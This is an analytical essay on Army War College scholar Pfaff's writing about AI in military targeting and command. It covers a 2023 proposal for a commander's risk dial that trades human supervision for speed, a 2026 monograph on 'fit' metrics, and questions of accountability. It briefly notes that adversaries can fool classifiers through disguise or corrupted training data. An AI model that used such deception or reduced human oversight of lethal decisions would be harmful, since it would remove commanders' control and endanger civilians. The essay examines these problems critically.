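The next step in the argument depends on seeing the military as a profession. The researchers compared it with medicine, as Pfaff and his co-authors had in 1999. A patient whose doctor uses AI for a diagnosis has to trust the doctor, the machine, and the doctor's ability to assess it. If the doctor lacks that ability, critical expertise lies outside the medical profession. Similarly, an army that cannot judge its own targeting software gives up some authority over its work to outsiders, and the public has less reason to trust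 it. People who lose trust in a profession may look elsewhere for the service or impose outside regulation.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from relying on outsiders to losing professional standing. Doctors have long used scanners they could not design, and armies have flown aircraft that companies build, yet medicine and the military are still professions. It matters more whether users can tell when the tool is failing, and the study's technical advice is mostly about that.

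### A dial for the commander

The Army divides targeting into four phases: deciding what to attack, detecting it, delivering the attack and assessing the result. The corps used AI mainly for detection, in which a classifier estimates whether images show, for example, a tank. Pfaff and colleagues expected a large war to involve thousands of targets a day and to favor the side that completed the cycle faster. They also departed from Pfaff's 2011 account of the trade-off between the mission, the force and civilians, arguing that faster and more precise fire could reduce the risk to all three.

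That holds only if the classifier is right. A classifier trained on pictures of tanks in the desert will probably misidentify a tank partly covered in snow. Accuracy figures can also mislead. Given ninety tanks and ten artillery pieces, a program that labels everything a tank is right 90 percent of the time but misses all the artillery. An enemy can also corrupt the training data or alter a vehicle's appearance. In one case, a small piece of tape on a stop sign made self-driving cars classify it as a 60-mile-an-hour speed sign.

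The researchers' main technical proposal was a dial on which the commander sets how much risk to accept. A commander supporting troops in a crowded city might set it low, and one whose own troops were about to be overrun might set it high. A controller would combine that setting with the classifier's confidence in each target. The setting and the confidence can each be low, moderate or high, and each of the nine combinations has its own level of human involvement. If both are low, people lead every step. If both are high, the software does everything until a leader reviews the target and gives the order to fire. The controller would use fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, such as 80 percent high and 20 percent moderate, so that a tiny change in confidence doesn't abruptly change the level of supervision.

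The scheme depends on an accurate confidence score. Pfaff and colleagues wrote that a dependable system is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, and that it reports less confidence when images differ from its training data. But an enemy who disguises a vehicle is trying to defeat those safeguards. A classifier can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and the scheme would then reduce supervision where the commander most needs it. The researchers suggested running several models at once to catch errors. They also proposed training classifiers to recognize things soldiers must not attack, so that a result of "80 percent tank; 10 percent school bus" would prompt a closer look.

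They called the choice between speed and meaningful human control a false dilemma, because machines perform better when people work with them. Their example was financial fraud, where analysts keep updating the software as criminals adapt. But analysts who update a model are not checking each of its decisions, and the dial lets a commander accept more risk in return for speed. The dilemma therefore still looks real. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry from a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

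Many of the other recommendations were about people. The Army should create new skill identifiers to track who has AI and data expertise, and should code some positions for more than one skill so that it can assign experts more flexibly. It should consider a technology corps, managed much like its logistics corps, and should teach the basics to new officers and other entrants. Each classifier should come with a "model card," a standard summary of its training data, performance and the conditions in which people should not use it. Senior officers should keep civilian leaders from relying too much on the technology.

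### Who answers if the machine is in charge

The study assumed that a human commander would set the dial. In the spring of 2023, Sparrow and Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, questioned that kind of assumption in a *Parameters* article, "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs." The defense analyst Paul Scharre had predicted "centaur" teams that combine human judgment with machine speed, and Pfaff had welcomed the prediction in 2020. Sparrow and Henschke thought that people were more likely to work under the control, supervision or command of AI. They called such teams "minotaurs," after the monster with a bull's head on a human body. They also defended this view in a podcast with Lushenko, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 1)*. In the second part, Henschke said that he had been especially interested in what this would mean for legitimacy.

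Pfaff and Henschke discussed both works in an August 2023 podcast, *The Ethics of Trusting AI*. Among other questions, they considered who is responsible when something goes wrong, and whether and when AI may make command decisions. In the study six months earlier, Pfaff and his colleagues had written that commanders are responsible for the accuracy of their risk assessments and for making sure that their staffs prepare the data for the place where they will use it. This is narrower than holding a commander responsible for every machine error. Investigators could also examine the log that the sample model card calls for, which records each detected object, the machine's confidence and the analyst's decision.

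In the hardest case, a commander chooses a sensible setting and the staff prepare the data well, but the classifier still misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, and nobody has done anything wrong. Pfaff and colleagues suggested judging the system by whether it does less harm than people working without it. That standard may justify using the system, but it does not identify anyone who should answer for any resulting deaths.

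If a machine also assessed the risk, the commander would have no judgment about risk to answer for, and Pfaff's solution would lose its basis. Yet his own principles do not forbid this, since in 2020 he had accepted systems beyond human intervention if they could match human soldiers. Formal control may not be much protection either. Pfaff had cited the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In his account, the crew could have overridden the computer at any time, but they trusted its identification of an enemy fighter over flight data that pointed to a civilian plane. An officer who approves targets at the lowest level of supervision, in a war with thousands of targets a day, could easily have only formal control.

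Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, also holds that responsibility in war remains human, but she thinks the debate should focus on whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than on how to make weapons comply with the law. Pfaff considered a version of this worry in 2020. He accepted that lower risks might make leaders readier to use force and recommended strict oversight, but he thought this had no bearing on whether a particular use of force was permissible. That is reasonable for a single strike, but his own test for buying a technology is broader, and under it a greater readiness to go to war counts against the purchase.

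## Director and journal editor, and the 2026 argument about AI in command

Pfaff moved into management after Carol Evans, the director of the Strategic Studies Institute, died suddenly in the spring of 2024. General Charles Flynn (2024), in *In Memoriam*, credited her with setting up the War College's China Landpower Studies Center earlier that year. By the end of August Pfaff was acting editor in chief of the college's quarterly journal, Parameters, according to its *Autumn 2024* (2024) issue. In November the college's *Decisive Point Podcast* introduced him as the institute's interim director, in an episode about escalation in the war between Israel and Hamas. He must have become permanent director by June 2025, when NSI's *2025 SMA Conference Bio Booklet* (2025) listed him as director of the institute and its press.

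Antulio Echevarria, a professor of strategy at the college, was editor in chief of the press and its journal between Pfaff's terms as acting editor and editor in chief. Echevarria held the post when the US Army War College's *Conversations on Strategy Podcast* interviewed him about his July 2025 book. Pfaff held the title by 17 December, when he signed Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2025) with his initials.

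The college also issued a new Strategic Questions Research List in 2025 to help its students choose research topics. In the podcast *The Strategic Questions Research List (SQRL)*, Pfaff, Shekleton and Manning explained how students could use the list and how it differed from earlier compendiums.

### One set of initials, two departments

Until the summer of 2026, SRAD stood for the Strategic Research and Analysis Department. Small Wars Journal's *The Strategic Studies Institute* describes it as one of the institute's three components, responsible for global and functional issues. According to the institute, Colonel Michael Long ran the department and Colonel Kyle Marcrum ran the China center. A notice of the reorganization appeared on the institute's *Strategic Insights* page on 28 July 2026. SRAD now stands for the Strategic Research and Assessment Department, which appears to have replaced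 the whole institute. The US Army War College had already used the new name in June, in the foreword to its *Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2026).

The new structure was in place by August, when Pfaff (2026) published *Fighting with Data*, his latest argument about AI in command. The monograph lists two groups under him. Long directs one that studies strategic competition, new technology and AI. Marcrum directs the other, which includes the China center and the specialists on Europe, Eurasia, the Middle East and the Western Hemisphere. Africa, which had its own director at the institute, is not listed. Pfaff still runs the press, so his responsibilities seem to have changed little. The mission statement changed more. The institute supported teaching and advised Army and Defense Department leaders, while the new department also offers to help operational units with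 doctrine, campaign planning and force design.

The monograph gives Pfaff's old title of research professor alongside the new one. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a *Parameters* commentary based on the monograph and published later that month, lists the professorship as a former post.

### From planning software to enemy intentions

Pfaff's 2023 study dealt mainly with classifiers. In December 2025 he and Blair Wilcox, a retired lieutenant colonel, turned to generative AI, which produces new text, images or plans on request. Their commentary, "Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter," offered the Army a roadmap. As Parameters summarized it, they wanted the Army to align the technology with doctrine, give people incentives to innovate, and manage the mental load on soldiers so that AI would not make their decisions worse.

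In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff cites that commentary as the source for a problem with Scale Donovan, a commercial planning tool that could not do geographic calculations. If a planner asked it to account for terrain or rates of movement, it would guess. Developers can fix that fairly easily by connecting a language model to mapping software. But no software can calculate what an enemy commander intends to do, and the monograph is mostly about questions of that kind.

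It begins with an imaginary group of armored vehicles in a contested valley. The formation looks routine, but a pattern-recognition model flags it because the vehicles are too far apart for a defense and too irregularly spaced for an attack. The soldiers in the operations center suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defenses or a command post. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. Meanwhile, the model searches earlier reports unprompted for a precedent and revises its analysis as evidence comes in.

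Without AI, separate staff sections would have to go through this material by hand and compare notes in briefings, giving the enemy time to move whatever it was moving. Pfaff admits that this older process is a deliberate "straw man," since the Army has already modernized much of it. His main point is that AI changes who does the thinking, with machines sorting and correlating the data and perhaps suggesting explanations, while people test interpretations and decide how much risk to take.

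He calls the soldiers' reasoning abduction, inferring the most plausible explanation for surprising facts. The soldiers reason that vehicles are harder to detect when they are far apart, so these may be hiding. Deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. One of his own examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two. He presents this argument as a deduction: all supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys, these trucks fit that description, so they are supply trucks. The conclusion would follow only if no other trucks fit the description, so the argument is a reasonable guess, much like the one about the armored vehicles.

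### Why a good record is not always enough

Pfaff takes the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether the objects in the valley are tanks, has a right answer that more data and computing power often help to find. A mystery, such as why those objects are so far apart, has no answer that anyone can confirm when it matters, because it involves intentions, deception and the enemy's reactions.

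For puzzles, he accepts the usual grounds for trusting a machine. Engineers test whether the model is correct and works in varied conditions, users record its successes and failures, and experts judge its assumptions. If a classifier labels an object a tank, an operator can check the image, and if the classifier keeps making mistakes, engineers can retrain it.

Nobody can check a prediction of enemy intent in this way before acting on it. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was sound, because the best available plan can fail, and a plan can succeed for reasons unrelated to the thinking behind it. Pfaff gives the example of Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War, in which Grant left his supply lines and moved between two enemy forces, against the accepted principles of the time and the views of his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman. The campaign succeeded,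 but Pfaff concedes that it may have been a gamble under political pressure. A staff that received the same advice from a machine would have had no good way to tell whether it reflected insight or luck.

The distinction is useful, but predictions and classifications are less different than Pfaff suggests. His own example of a spurious correlation is a classifier that seemed to separate huskies from wolves but was responding to snow in the background. Telling the two animals apart is a puzzle, yet the classifier's good record was still misleading. Some predictions also build up a record. If a system puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent on a hundred occasions and about seventy attacks follow, commanders have learned something about its reliability, although no single attack could have proved it right or wrong. Pfaff and his co-authors applied the same test to classifiers in 2023.

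The test works less well in war because there are few comparable occasions and an enemy who learns what the system looks for will behave differently. In a note to the commentary, Pfaff includes a related point from Glenn Downing of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, that a model with high statistical reliability may be the worst at predicting because it misses the unlikely cases. No record can show whether a rejected plan would have done better, either. So Pfaff's argument is strongest for whole plans and for enemies who adapt, and weaker for short-range predictions, such as whether a unit will move by morning.

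### When reliability makes people less watchful

A system's good record also affects the people who rely on the system. Pfaff draws on *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* by John Zerilli and colleagues. A system may be too fast and complex for an operator to control. An operator who only watches a screen pays less attention over time and loses the skills needed to take over. People also tend to believe a machine that is usually right, even when they know it sometimes fails. Users stay alert when a machine is unreliable, so AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

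In the commentary, Pfaff adds that the evidence on attention is mixed. Switching rapidly between tasks can hurt performance, but recent studies do not show that people have lost the ability to concentrate. This qualifies the argument's point about attention, but the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right does not depend on that point.

He warns that an army that hands more and more of its thinking to machines may lose people who can tell when the machines are wrong. He compares this to the experience of prehistoric Natufian hunters, who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males, so they hunted the largest males. The remaining males were small and had small offspring, and in time the herd stopped being a good source of food.

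Zerilli and colleagues recommend shifting tasks between people and machines as conditions change, as some self-driving cars do. Pfaff thinks this reduces the danger but doesn't help much where nobody can check the output. He would rather accept the paradox and design systems that warn people when their dependence on the machine is creating new risks. But people can get used to warnings too. Pfaff also expects soldiers to question outputs and notice when a model drifts, which requires the vigilance that a reliable machine erodes. A commander could measure that vigilance directly by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch, but none of the measures Pfaff proposes does this.

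### What the three kinds of fit measure

Pfaff proposes asking instead whether the whole arrangement of people, machines and data suits the environment where it must work, which he calls fit. The idea comes partly from the Air Force colonel John Boyd, who compared armies to living things that survive by discarding old mental models and building better ones. It also draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which the crew, charts and instruments together produce a position that no sailor works out alone. Pfaff calls the approach "ecocognitive," a term from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, because it treats knowledge as arising between thinkers, their tools and their surroundings.

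He divides fit into three kinds. Representational fit concerns the picture of the battlefield, inferential fit concerns the explanations people and machines draw from it, and output and adaptive fit concerns the resulting decisions and what the system learns from them. The monograph proposes thirteen measures.

| Kind of fit | Measure | What a staff would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fidelity | Accuracy at a useful level of detail |
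| Representation | Efficiency and survivability | Demands on power and bandwidth, and signals that could reveal the unit's position |
| Representation | Scalability and flexibility | Ease of adding new data and of moving between local and strategic information |
| Representation | Anomaly and trend detection | Real anomalies found, real ones missed and false alarms |
| Representation | Uncertainty representation | Whether the system makes clear what it does not know |
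| Representation | Intelligibility | Whether people understand the situation better or merely see more data |
| Inference | Plausibility | How much of the evidence a hypothesis explains, ignores or contradicts |
| Inference | Coherence | Consistency within the hypothesis and with existing knowledge |
| Inference | Contextual fit | Whether the hypothesis tracks the factors that matter now |
| Inference | Action-guiding value | Whether it reduces uncertainty enough for the commander to act |
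| Output and adaptation | Output quality | Whether decisions are appropriate, correct, timely and consistent |
| Output and adaptation | Feedback responsiveness | How well the system revises its models after seeing results |
| Output and adaptation | Reassessment capacity | Ability to consider other plans, other goals and later consequences |

Anomaly detection has the most exact measure, the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real anomalies that the model finds. If a model flags twenty formations, twelve of them truly unusual, and misses four other unusual ones, its precision is 12/20, or 0.6, and its recall is 12/16, or 0.75. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 0.67 in this case. A model that flagged everything would have perfect recall but would not score well, because its precision would be poor.

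To judge plausibility, the staff would list competing explanations for the vehicles' spacing, including the possibility that it means nothing. They would weight the relevant factors and score how well each explanation fits the evidence. Air-defense signals from the area, for example, would favor the idea that the vehicles are protecting something. The staff would check coherence separately, because an explanation can match the sensor reports from the valley and still contradict what the force knows about the enemy's wider operation or supplies. They would repeat all the scoring in each decision cycle and track how the scores changed.

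Action-guiding value combines the other inferential scores and compares the result with the commander's threshold for action. Pfaff acknowledges that this threshold makes the measure partly subjective, since one commander will accept more risk than another.

### Judging fit before the battle

Pfaff thinks nobody can fully judge fit in advance. An anonymous reviewer of the monograph asked whether a reliable fit is possible when the environment keeps changing, and whether anyone could know they had achieved it. Pfaff replied that a force needs only a good-enough fit, meaning a better one than its competitors have. In the commentary he makes the same point with predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. But unlike a predator, which learns whether it has caught enough by hunting, a commander wants to know before the battle whether to trust the system.

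A staff can measure some things beforehand, including the system's radio emissions, its false alarms and whether its output indicates uncertainty. But fidelity and the F1 score can be calculated only if someone knows the right answer, so they are measures of reliability. This is consistent with Pfaff's description of fit as a complement to reliability, but it means the new measures are most dependable where the old ones already worked.

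Output quality is the hardest to assess. Pfaff wants the chosen action to contribute more to the goal than any alternative would have, and says this can't be fully assessed until after execution. Even then, a commander sees only the result of the action taken. The same difficulty led him to reject past accuracy as a sufficient basis for trusting a plan.

The staff's own scores may also be biased. Pfaff wants systems to have "cognitive resonance," which Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz define as how closely a system's recommendations match a decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system could score well by confirming what commanders already believe. Pfaff warns that trust based on human experience can reinforce bias, and a recommendation as unconventional as Grant's would probably have scored badly with Sherman. Other measures, such as plausibility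 and coherence, could counteract this, but people who share the commander's assumptions would score those too.

Pfaff reports no trial of the thirteen measures. He writes that the metrics "could include" them, and one of his four recommendations is to develop metrics of this kind. The closest thing to a test in the monograph is an earlier study of the Commander Support Environment, a set of tools that combined sensor data and field reports. Douglas Peters and colleagues used eight older criteria, including timeliness and correctness, to study decisions made with it. They found the criteria of little use unless they knew the context and reasons behind each decision, which is one reason Pfaff added measures of feedback.

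His field evidence is about how many people the work takes and how many systems can be linked. He watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting for four years, and he cites a 2024 report that its fire support section did with 20 people what had taken many more in the Iraq War. In the Army's Ivy Sting exercises, a newer command system at first linked one firing system to one command node, and later linked three firing systems to six nodes. Both results suggest that the tools can help, but neither shows whether a staff with better fit scores makes better decisions.

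Exercises could provide such a test, because the officers playing the enemy can say afterward what they intended, and researchers can check readings of their intentions against those accounts. If high plausibility scores regularly went with correct readings, Pfaff would have evidence that the scores mean something, although a real enemy might behave differently from a colleague playing one.

The issue of *Parameters* with Pfaff's commentary also has an article on a test of AI systems alone. According to the journal's *From the Editor in Chief* (2026), three faculty panels gave four commercial systems the War College's capstone examination. John Nagl, who had written with Pfaff about risk and the officer's duty in 1999, co-wrote the article. He and his co-authors wanted the military to test commercial AI through dialogue in its own field. On Pfaff's view, such a test would be incomplete unless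 it also examined the officers who use the AI.

Pfaff was editing the journal that published his commentary and directing the press that published his monograph. In his editor's note, he called his own commentary "a crucial blueprint." The monograph did go through peer review, and he credits reviewers with several of its hardest questions.

### What he kept and changed from 2023

Pfaff still thinks a record of accuracy is a reasonable basis for trusting a classifier, and he cites the 2023 study when he explains how operators can check whether a classifier has found a tank. He still wants officers to understand the technology and commanders to decide how much risk to accept. The threshold for action in the new measures serves much the same purpose as the dial he proposed in 2023, which let a commander trade human supervision for speed.

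Pfaff's view of the trade-off between speed and human control changed most. In 2023 he and his co-authors called the choice between them a false dilemma. In the 2026 commentary, he writes that faster and better decisions often compete, and that commanders have to balance machine speed with human control. His argument about watchfulness also counts against the dial. People already watch a usually accurate machine less closely, and the dial relaxed supervision of confident classifiers further. He does not discuss the dial in the new monograph, so it is unclear whether he would still recommend it.

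He is also less certain about responsibility than in 2023, when he and his co-authors gave commanders specific duties to answer for. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff asks how an army can hold one commander accountable for a decision that relied on knowledge no single person held. He repeats his 2020 warning that a strict standard may discourage commanders from using the machines, and notes that a looser one could let people use the machine's opacity to hide failures. He leaves the question open, though he expects the answer to affect how engineers design these systems.
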